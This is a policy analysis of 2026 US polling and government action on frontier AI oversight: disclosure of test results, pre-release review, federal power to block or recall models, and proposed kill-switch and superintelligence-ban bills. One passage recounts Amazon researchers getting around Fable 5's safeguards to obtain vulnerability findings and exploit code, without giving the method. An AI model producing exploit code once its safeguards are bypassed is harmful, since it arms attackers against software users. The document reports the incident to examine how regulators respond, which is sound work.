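Companies and officials have argued most about delay. A May draft of the executive order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) reports that Trump pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness. The public may wait longer than the 30 days in the signed order, because that period ends when trusted partners get the model and public release usually comes later, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026).

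If every leading American developer faced the same wait, none would fall behind the others. Foreign developers could still gain, so the competitiveness argument has some force. But a month's delay is a small drawback if the review catches a serious flaw. Annual audits like those in Illinois avoid the delay, but a company could release a model and replace it before any audit takes place.

A shortage of qualified evaluators is the more practical obstacle. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose writers include Scott Singer (lead) and Ziosi, concludes that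 California also needs to strengthen its evaluation system. Requiring a review before every release now could lead to long queues or superficial checks.

There are good reasons to phase in a review requirement. Governments can pay for more evaluators, and Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to prepare. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A rule limited to the most powerful systems would also apply to only a few companies. But none of this shows that there will be enough evaluators when the requirement takes effect.

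The small pool of experts also makes it harder to find independent reviewers. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Illinois bans financial interests between auditor and developer and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still hires the auditor, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

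Government testers don't depend on that income, but they face other pressures. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could shape or suppress the center's findings. Others think the move could bring the center more influence and money, according to ABC News.

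The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June order, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The extra step would take time, but these centers already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would be financially independent of developers. They would still work for the Defense Department, however, and federal agencies would keep the final decision.

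## Federal power to block a release

The third rule on Verasight's list would let the federal government "block the release of an AI system" that "is found to pose a risk". Of all respondents, 45% strongly supported the rule, another 36% supported it, and 19% opposed it, including 6% who strongly opposed it. Strong support was about ten points lower than for disclosure and eight points lower than for independent review.

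The rule also covered more systems than the other two. Disclosure and review applied to companies' "most powerful AI systems", but the blocking power applied to any AI system. Read literally, it would let officials block a small firm's customer-service chatbot. Most respondents probably assumed that it covered only powerful systems, like the two rules listed above it. Some may not have, which could explain part of the lower support.

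### What counts as a finding of risk

Verasight didn't specify who would make the finding. A cabinet secretary, a technical agency, an outside evaluator or a court could do it, and each would work at a different speed and under different pressures. The survey also set no standard of evidence and no minimum level of danger. Every AI system poses some risk, so a literal reading would let the government block any release. Respondents presumably had a more serious danger in mind, but their answers don't show how serious.

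Verasight also did not say what a company could do if it thought the government was wrong. This omission matters most, because the question was worded as if the government's finding were correct. Agreeing that the government should stop a dangerous system is easier than saying what should happen when officials believe a system is dangerous and its developer denies it. The Trump administration and Anthropic were having that argument while Verasight conducted its interviews.

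### The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Like the later 5.1 versions, they were the same model under two names, one with stricter safeguards than the other. Fable 5 went to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyberdefense, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House.

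*Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that officials phoned Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models. At 5:21 p.m., the company received notice of export controls. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a special license to distribute either model abroad or share it with foreign nationals, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

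The letter did not explain the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defense of the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had discovered the weakness, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this and told the Times that Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quoted a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness."

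The government had some reason to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities, so an official who learned of one gap in them could reasonably fear a larger one. Two days before the order, Amodei had also published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that the government arguably did this when it acted on a cybersecurity risk that an Amazon researcher had reported.

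In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the flaws as minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company said it knew of no method that defeated the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. It argued that perfect safeguards were probably impossible for any developer, so a rule of recalling models over narrow weaknesses would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it also wrote that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order met none of those principles.

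Later evidence mostly supported Anthropic's position on the technical question. The company gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including older and weaker ones, and all eight could do it. These were Anthropic's own tests, but several officials also told the Times that Amazon's document was misleading and that OpenAI's best model had the same capabilities.

The two sides also seem to have measured risk differently. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with what attackers could already get elsewhere, while the administration's defenders focused on the failure of safeguards on an unusually capable model. Either approach fits the phrase "pose a risk". Regulators who count only added danger can never block a model that is as dangerous as its rivals, even if all of them become very dangerous. But if regulators block a model without considering its rivals, attackers may switch to another one.

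A political dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic made the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the June order by celebrating the Pentagon's break with the company. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

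Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, suspected retaliation and asked why a model too dangerous for citizens of allied countries would be safe for Americans. A more innocent explanation for this difference is that export law covers foreigners, and the government had no equivalent law for Americans. It is harder to explain why the government singled out Anthropic. Even so, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), though otherwise scathing about the administration, allows that the order may have been legitimate.

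The government eased its controls in stages. On June 26, Lutnick let selected trusted organizations use Mythos 5, while Fable 5, the model with more safeguards, stayed offline. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that officials were still wary of making the technology widely available. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

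The settlement did not establish who was right. In practice, the commerce secretary made the finding, using evidence from a company that both invested in Anthropic and supplied it. The Commerce Department's own earlier tests of Fable 5 had raised no significant concerns. National Security Agency officials took no part in the decision, even though Trump's June 2 order had just given the agency's director the job of deciding which models needed special attention. Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond and received no hearing. It wrote afterward that governments still had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

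### Blocking compared with other powers

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the order arrived, so the government was really recalling a product, not blocking a release. People often use "block" for several powers that work quite differently:

| Power | What the government does | What happens if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Block a release | Stops a particular system from coming out | The company can release it |
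| Delay a release | Makes the company wait for a fix or a fixed period | The company can release it |
| Require approval first | Forbids release until officials agree | The company cannot release it |
| Recall a system | Makes the company withdraw a released system | The system stays available |
| Ban a class of systems | Forbids every system of a certain kind | The company still cannot release it |

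The federal government has few people who can test AI models. An overstretched agency will let some dangerous systems through if it only has the power to block releases, and will hold up safe ones if every release needs its approval. Someone may reasonably support a blocking power but oppose an approval requirement, so the 81% support for a blocking power in Verasight's poll should not be taken as support for licensing.

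Recalling a model does more damage to customers than blocking its release, because they may already depend on it. A recall also works only if the developer keeps the model on its own computers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that nobody can practically contain an open model once its developer has published it. The government would therefore have to act before an open model is released.

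ARI's May poll of Republican voters included two narrower questions. One asked whether, if national security experts determined that a new system posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat, the federal government should be able to delay its public release until the company had addressed the risks. Of those polled, 81% said yes, 8% said no and 10% were not sure.

ARI's result matches Verasight's 81%, but only by coincidence, since the two polls surveyed different populations and offered different answer options. ARI's question is more informative about what people would accept. ARI specified who would make the finding, the kind of threat and when the delay would end, all of which make the power easier to support. But ARI also let people say they were not sure, and among those who gave a definite answer, about 91% favored the power to delay. The question also came last, after several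 that favored oversight, which probably raised support.

In its other question, ARI asked which statement best described how the government should treat risky AI systems. Half chose a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for new medicines, 41% chose a rule that the government must approve systems as safe and secure before release, and 9% chose neither.

The government approval and FDA options overlap, because a company generally can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. Someone who wanted mandatory approval could have chosen either, so the results don't show that most Republicans rejected it. The combined 91% for the two options doesn't measure support for mandatory approval either, since some people may have pictured the FDA option as a review without a veto. Respondents who wanted only a power to delay had no suitable option.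 The results show broad acceptance of some federal check before release, but little about how strict it should be.

### Legal authority in December 2026

Congress has not given any agency a general power to stop the release of an AI model, and Trump's voluntary June 2 order did not create one. The administration used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the Anthropic order. That law lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners.

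The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that officials have used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

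The main legal question is whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether this covers ordinary chatbot use. Users never see the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

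The government's best reply is that foreign developers can train their own models on a large number of answers from an American one, a practice known as distillation that Anthropic has warned about. But the essay points out that under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as this kind of export, even though a skilled programmer can similarly work backward from the program to something like its original code.

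Rozenshtein finds the government's position somewhat more plausible, because the answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone carry out cyberattacks. That argument would better support limits on dangerous answers than a ban on all foreign use, unless the safeguards were too weak to separate those answers from harmless ones. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, which is hard to reconcile with an order that covered Canadians. A customer sued on June 23, a week before the government lifted the controls. In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign use of American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein sees the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use.

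Even as the government interprets it, export law is a poor substitute for the power to block a release that Verasight asked about, because a company that could reliably verify nationality could have kept both models available to Americans.

Officials can also restrict a release through an informal request. On June 26, two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. The administration agreed to a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it had just seen a competitor receive an order. Such informal pressure is also hard to challenge in court because the company has no order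 to appeal.

### Bills and proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the federal government power over AI systems after their release. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the secretary of homeland security could order developers to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

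Descriptions of the bill differ on when the secretary could act. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) refers to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", while Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* refers to a model that causes such harm. The first description would let the secretary act on a warning like Amazon's if the danger were grave enough, while the second would require waiting for a disaster to begin.

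Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The term usually means AI far beyond human ability, so this definition would cover many more systems. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

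Neither bill had become law by early December. Verasight's result is reasonable evidence that the idea behind the Kill Switch Act would be popular, though Verasight asked about stopping a release, not shutting down a product already in use. The result is weak evidence about support for the Sanders and Casar bill, because a person can want officials to stop systems that fail a safety test without wanting to outlaw a whole class of systems or pause development.

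Anthropic, a company the rules would cover, gives the most detailed answer to the questions Verasight left open. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, suggests that an agency could act if a developer's own assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place. The harm would have to involve biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, or automated research that could make those dangers worse. The agency could also act if a developer skipped a required evaluation or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. OpenAI's milder proposal from the same period would not let the evaluator block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's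 *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Anthropic lists several optional protections against misuse of the power. The agency might have to persuade a court before imposing any penalty, though it could take temporary measures in an emergency. It might also have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could ask for fast judicial review. Brown doubts that such protections can work and thinks any power to stop releases will invite favoritism. The risk of favoritism is a good reason to limit officials' discretion, but without any federal power to block a release, only the company selling a dangerous model would decide whether to release it.

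One of the optional limits would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. In the June dispute, Lutnick could not have acted against Fable 5 based on Amazon's report unless Anthropic or an independent evaluator had also found a significant danger. This limit would protect companies from officials with a grudge, but it would also prevent the agency from acting if the developer and a properly conducted evaluation had both missed a real threat.

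## Who should decide whether a model is safe

After asking about the three rules, Verasight asked whether AI companies' own regulatory proposals serve the public, whether people trust the government or Anthropic more to judge a model, and who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree. At least a third of respondents said they were unsure on each of these questions, an option that wasn't available on the question about the rules.

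| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What AI companies' regulatory proposals are designed to do | Primarily benefit the companies | 43% |
| | Primarily protect the public | 9% |
| | Both equally | 15% |
| | Not sure or not enough information | 33% |
| Whom respondents trust more to determine whether the model is safe | The US government | 30% |
| | Anthropic | 14% |
| | Not familiar enough with the situation | 56% |
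| Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes | The government | 49% |
| | AI companies | 15% |
| | Not sure | 35% |

### Suspicion of companies' proposals

Verasight began the first of these questions by saying that AI companies "have proposed regulations for the AI industry", without naming a company or a proposal. 43% of respondents, or nearly two-thirds of the 67% who gave an opinion, thought the proposals mainly served the companies. That answer included the accusation that companies shape rules to favor established firms and block competition. Verasight offered no separate answer for people who suspected another motive, such as seeking good publicity or heading off stricter laws, so the 43% probably includes people with different suspicions.

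Companies had proposed much of what respondents had just endorsed. Anthropic's framework, published that month, includes versions of all three rules. OpenAI's plan would require a government evaluation before a model's release and would require the findings to be published, but it would not let the evaluator block the model. Since 89% of respondents supported disclosure and 43% thought companies' proposals were self-serving, at least 32% held both views (89 + 43 − 100). Some of them may not have known what the companies had proposed. Others may have thought that a rule can be good even if the company proposing it gains from it.

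The suspicion about competition has some basis. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth for startups trying to build a frontier model. OpenAI did not say which models the plan would cover or who would pay, so the institute could not tell whether it would protect newcomers or entrench the leading companies. The plan would also override state laws on the same risks, possibly years before the federal replacement was ready.

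Anthropic's proposal is less open to the criticism that it would block newcomers. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and each year either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic also opposes overriding state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strict as the strongest measures in its framework. Even so, a rich company can comply with such rules more easily than one that has just crossed the threshold.

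### Trust in the government and Anthropic

According to a headline in Verasight's June 29 report, public trust in the government as a judge of AI safety is double the trust in Anthropic. The poll's figures support this, with 30% for the government, slightly more than twice the 14% for Anthropic. If the sample is treated as random with an effective size of about 1,225, sampling error alone allows a ratio from about 1.8 to 2.6.

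The headline is still misleading, because 56% of respondents picked neither side. It also suggests that Verasight measured how strongly people trusted each side, when it only counted how many chose each. Someone who distrusted both, but Anthropic slightly more, would count as trusting the government. A fairer headline would be that most Americans had no opinion, and those who did favored the government by about two to one.

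Verasight's July 13 data page leads with the 56% who did not pick a side, which is better, but it introduces a new error. It reports that "among the rest" about twice as many people trust the government (30%) as Anthropic (14%), but those figures are shares of all respondents. Among the 44% who picked a side, about 68% chose the government and 32% chose Anthropic.

It is also unclear what respondents knew when they answered. Verasight asked whom they would trust more, if forced to choose, "to determine whether the model is safe". The June 29 report shows that the question was about the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the published questionnaire does not describe "the model" or "the situation". Respondents may have read a summary of the dispute first, or they may have had to work out which model Verasight meant.

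A summary could easily have changed the result. Mentioning only that officials had acted on a reported security flaw would have favored the government, while adding Anthropic's claim that other public models could find the same flaws would have helped the company. Without the text, nobody outside Verasight can tell how balanced the question was.

Anthropic had other disadvantages. Only 51% of respondents had heard of its chatbot, Claude, and 9% had used it in the past 30 days. Many people were therefore comparing the federal government with a company they barely knew. If respondents saw the questions in numbered order, they had also just answered one about whether AI companies use regulation to block competitors.

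### Competence, authority and preference

Only 30% of respondents trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge the model, yet 81% supported letting the government block risky systems. At least 51% therefore supported the blocking power without trusting the government over Anthropic in the dispute. Most of them must have been among the 56% who didn't know enough about the dispute, because only 14% chose Anthropic.

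Lack of familiarity explains part of the gap. The rest is easier to understand after separating three ideas that "trust" tends to run together:

- Trusting a body's competence means expecting it to do a job well.
- Granting a body authority means thinking it should have the power to decide.
- Preferring a body means choosing it over a particular alternative.

Someone can doubt that federal officials understand AI and still want them to be able to stop a dangerous release, especially if the alternative is to leave the decision to the company that built the model.

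Verasight's question about the blocking power concerned authority, and its question about Anthropic concerned which of two judges respondents preferred. The question about the final say covered both, because respondents had to choose between the government and the companies.

On that last question, respondents chose the government over the companies by more than three to one. Only 15% chose the companies, even though Verasight's wording slightly favored them by giving a reason for that option ("they understand the technology better than regulators") and none for the government option. Among people with an opinion, about 77% wanted the government to have the final say.

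Still, 81% of respondents supported the blocking power while 49% said that the government should generally prevail in a dispute, so at least 32% supported the first but did not say the second. Part of the reason is that respondents could answer "I'm not sure" about disputes but not about the blocking power. The blocking question was also about models already found to pose a risk, whereas siding with the government in a dispute means accepting that it may sometimes block a safe model.

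### Confidence in the government and companies

Pew Research Center asked more directly about competence in a survey of 5,119 adults on February 17–23, 2026. Its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), published in June, reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The full answers are in Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026).

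| Confidence | Government to regulate AI effectively | Companies to develop and use AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 1% | 2% |
| Quite a bit | 4% | 6% |
| Some | 20% | 25% |
| Not too much | 41% | 38% |
| None | 26% | 21% |
| Not sure | 7% | 6% |

Pew's respondents rated the government slightly lower than the companies, while Verasight's chose the government over Anthropic by two to one. The results are compatible because Pew asked people to rate each side at its own job, and Verasight asked them to choose which side should decide whether a model is safe. A person could think companies develop AI fairly responsibly and still not want them to judge their own products.

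When Pew asked about the government, 7% of respondents were unsure, compared with 56% when Verasight asked about the dispute. Most people evidently have a general opinion of the government, even if they can't apply it to a dispute over one model.

Confidence in the government to regulate AI depends partly on who is in office. In August 2024, under President Biden, 54% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans lacked that confidence. By February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 74% and 61%. (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party with that party.) The reversal had appeared within about two months of Trump's return to office. In March 2025, Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

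Confidence in companies also split by party. In 2024, about 60% of Democrats and of Republicans lacked confidence in them, but by 2026 that share had risen to 65% among Democrats and fallen to 53% among Republicans. A change of president explains this split less directly, though some people may have come to associate the AI industry with the administration.

Party loyalty does not fully explain confidence in the government, since most Republicans lacked confidence even with their own party in power. But it does suggest a practical problem with letting a federal agency block models, because many people's willingness to believe the agency when it declared a model unsafe would depend on who was president. Distrust of official information also extends beyond AI. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than half of adults trust information from government agencies.

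*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a later AP-NORC survey, conducted in October. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. That disapproval partly reflects opinions of Trump in general. Nearly half of the respondents must have held both views, so disapproving of Trump's handling did not stop many people from wanting the government to act.

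### Why people may want a regulator they distrust

*Regulation and Distrust*, a 2010 economics paper by Aghion, Algan and colleagues, examined a similar puzzle across countries. It compared international survey answers about trust with the number of steps needed to open a business legally. Countries where people trusted one another less had more regulation, and distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in regulation among up to 57 countries.

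They argue that people vote for regulation when they expect many businesses to harm others, for example by polluting or selling dangerous goods. The officials who enforce it may be corrupt, but voters can still prefer them to uncontrolled businesses. The survey data fit this account, since distrustful people wanted more state control even where they thought the government was corrupt and ineffective.

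The theory could help explain American opinion on AI. In Verasight's June survey, 37% said AI companies do more harm than good and 27% said they do more good. The theory applies as long as people think a careless company could do more damage than a clumsy regulator, even if they don't trust the government more than the companies.

However, the evidence from other countries is only suggestive. It concerns rules on starting businesses and employing workers, and the correlation did not hold among poorer countries. Nobody has shown that the same reasoning explains Verasight's 81%.

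### Independent experts as a third choice

In Verasight's poll, 89% of respondents supported review by independent evaluators, but the question about trust that followed let them choose only the government or the company whose model was in dispute.

Independent judges tend to rank first when pollsters offer them as an option. Anthropic (2026) published results from a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted in November and December 2025. Asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 43% named independent experts, 20% the federal government and 15% AI companies. Respondents could evidently choose more than one institution, since the shares for all of them add up to more than 100%. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but the result is unfavorable to AI companies, including Anthropic.

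In the same survey, 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, while 19% trusted state or local government. Even if nobody trusted both state or local government and the federal government, at least 32% must have wanted government involvement while trusting neither. This supports the distinction between competence and authority. The survey was also much larger than Verasight's.

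One way to reconcile these preferences is to let independent experts judge a model and the government act on their findings. Anthropic's proposed limit on an agency's discretion would do roughly this. But people may agree on independent experts partly because the phrase is vague. It could cover a university scientist, a testing company or a campaign group, and each would get less support if a poll named it specifically.

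"The U.S. government" is also vague, since it could mean the president, Congress, an intelligence agency or a technical office. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) describes the White House giving the National Security Agency the job of evaluating risks, while OpenAI prefers civilian scientists at the Commerce Department. Some of Verasight's respondents might have trusted one of these evaluators but not the other.

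Companies came first when Verasight's *March 2026 Variety Survey* (2026) asked instead who should be "primarily responsible" for AI safety. Of 3,846 adults, 43% chose the companies developing AI, 28% the government and 26% an independent body. But 90% of the same sample wanted at least some government regulation, so the result doesn't mean that they wanted companies to regulate themselves.

### Polls on the Pentagon dispute

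Earlier in 2026, two polls found more support for Anthropic than for the government in the company's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, commissioned the first poll, for which Morning Consult interviewed 1,976 adults on February 25. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67% thought technology companies had a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government wanted to use them differently.

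The second poll, described in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), surveyed 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12. By then Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

| Poll | Question | Government or military | Company | Other or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February | May companies restrict uses, or must they give the military full access? | 29% | 53% | 18% |
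| Change Research, March | Who decides if a company objects to a military use? | 17% | 42% | 41%, including 23% for a compromise |
| Change Research, March | Anthropic or Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth? | 31% | 47% | 21% |
| Verasight, June | Who should have the final say in AI safety disputes? | 49% | 15% | 35% |
| Verasight, June | Whom do you trust more to judge the model? | 30% | 14% | 56% |

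In both the Pentagon dispute and the June dispute, more people sided with whoever wanted more caution. In the first, Anthropic wanted to limit what AI could do and the government wanted fewer limits. In June, the government wanted to restrict a model that Anthropic wanted to keep available. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the public turned against Anthropic between March and June.

Many people may have sided with Anthropic because they agreed with its two limits, without thinking that companies should generally overrule the government. Other results from ITIF's poll support this explanation, with 79% saying a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force and 54% saying AI-powered mass surveillance was too dangerous and violated privacy and civil liberties.

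The government's role was also different, since the Pentagon was a customer that wanted to use a product, while the Commerce Department in June was acting as a regulator. People can believe both that a company may refuse to sell its product for a purpose it finds wrong and that it should not certify that product as safe. They have more reason to want someone outside the government to set limits when the government itself might misuse a system.

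Question wording probably widened the gap. ITIF asked respondents to choose between restrictions and full access, and mentioned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, two uses that many of them already disliked. Change Research described Anthropic's limits as a way to prevent misuse and Hegseth's position as a duty to support national defense "without conditions". Someone who wanted the military to have broad but not unlimited access might therefore have chosen Anthropic.

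Naming Hegseth also made the question more partisan. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Change Research wrote that support for Anthropic's position "holds across party lines", which its own figures contradict. The partisan difference was much smaller in ITIF's question about restrictions, where 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans favored letting companies set them.

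On a plainer question in Verasight's March survey, 59% agreed that AI companies should make their technology available to the military. Agreeing did not necessarily mean siding with the Pentagon against Anthropic, which was already providing its technology under a $200 million contract and objected only to particular uses.

The best test of the caution explanation would be a dispute in which a company wanted to withhold a model as unsafe and the government wanted it released. If most people sided with the company, that would suggest they care more about caution than about who has the final say.

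## Differences by party and age

Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answers about all three rules and about who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree.

| Verasight question | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety-test results | 89% | 90% | 88% | 2 |
| Independent review before release | 89% | 91% | 87% | 4 |
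| Federal power to block a release | 81% | 83% | 80% | 3 |
| Government should have the final say | 49% | 53% | 52% | 1 |

These gaps are too small to distinguish from sampling error. Verasight has not published how many Democrats and how many Republicans were in the sample. If each party made up between 30% and 45% of the sample, chance alone could produce a gap of about four points on disclosure and independent review, and about five on the blocking power.

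For the June poll, Verasight published the split between strong and ordinary support by age but not by party, so Democrats and Republicans may differ in how strongly they support these measures even though their totals are similar. In Verasight's March survey, 92% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans wanted at least some government regulation of AI, but 65% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans wanted "significant" regulation.

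The parties probably differed more over the dispute about Anthropic's models. Among Republicans, 38% trusted the government more to judge the model and 9% trusted Anthropic more. Among all respondents, the figures were 30% and 14%. Verasight's report indicates that Democrats also preferred the government, but gives no figure for them.

### A wider gap in the Annenberg survey

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adult citizens from June 16 to July 19, which included both days of Verasight's interviews. The research firm SSRS conducted the survey, mostly online, with a probability-based panel. SSRS asked respondents whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The results by party come from the center's topline report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

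| The government has done | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 68% | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| About the right amount | 22% | 12% | 30% | 31% |
| Too much | 8% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

Democrats and Republicans differed by 22 points, with a margin of error of roughly seven, on whether the government had regulated AI too little. Republicans were hardly more likely than Democrats to think it had regulated too much. Nearly all the disagreement was between people who wanted more regulation and people who were satisfied with what the government had done.

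The most likely explanation is that Annenberg asked people to judge a record that, in the summer of 2026, belonged largely to a Republican administration, while Verasight asked about proposals it didn't attribute to anyone. A Democrat and a Republican can both want companies to publish their test results and still disagree about whether President Trump has done enough.

*Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that Democrats and Republicans differed more over Trump's handling of AI policy than over their own priorities for AI. Only 4% of Democrats approved of his handling of AI policy, compared with 40% of Republicans. Asked what they prioritized most in AI, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety over innovation.

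Two other things probably contribute to the difference between Verasight and Annenberg. One is that when 89% of people support a rule, the parties can't differ much. In a sample split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, the largest possible gap would be 22 points, with all Democrats and 78% of Republicans in support.

Democrats may also simply want more regulation. The 14-point gap on "significant" regulation in Verasight's March survey came from a question that asked how much regulation people wanted, not how well the government was performing. In a May poll reported by Axios (2026), 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Some of the 22-point gap in Annenberg's survey may therefore have little to do with Trump.

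### What happens when a proposal has a name attached

Verasight tested whether naming the sponsor changed support for the public stock fund. It randomly assigned 841 respondents to read that "Senator Bernie Sanders" had proposed the legislation and 849 to read that "a Senator" had, with otherwise identical wording. Support among Republicans was 59% without Sanders's name and 48% with it. Among all respondents, it was 69% without his name and 64% with it.

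The poll randomly assigned respondents to the two versions, so the name is the only systematic difference between the groups. If Republicans made up 30% to 45% of each group, the margin of error on their 11-point drop is about eight to ten points, so the true effect could be small or nearly twice the measured drop. The five-point drop among all respondents is about as big as its margin of error.

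Sanders's name also seems to have made opinions firmer on both sides. The share who "somewhat" supported the fund was 48% without his name and 40% with it, while strong support and strong opposition were each three points higher with it.

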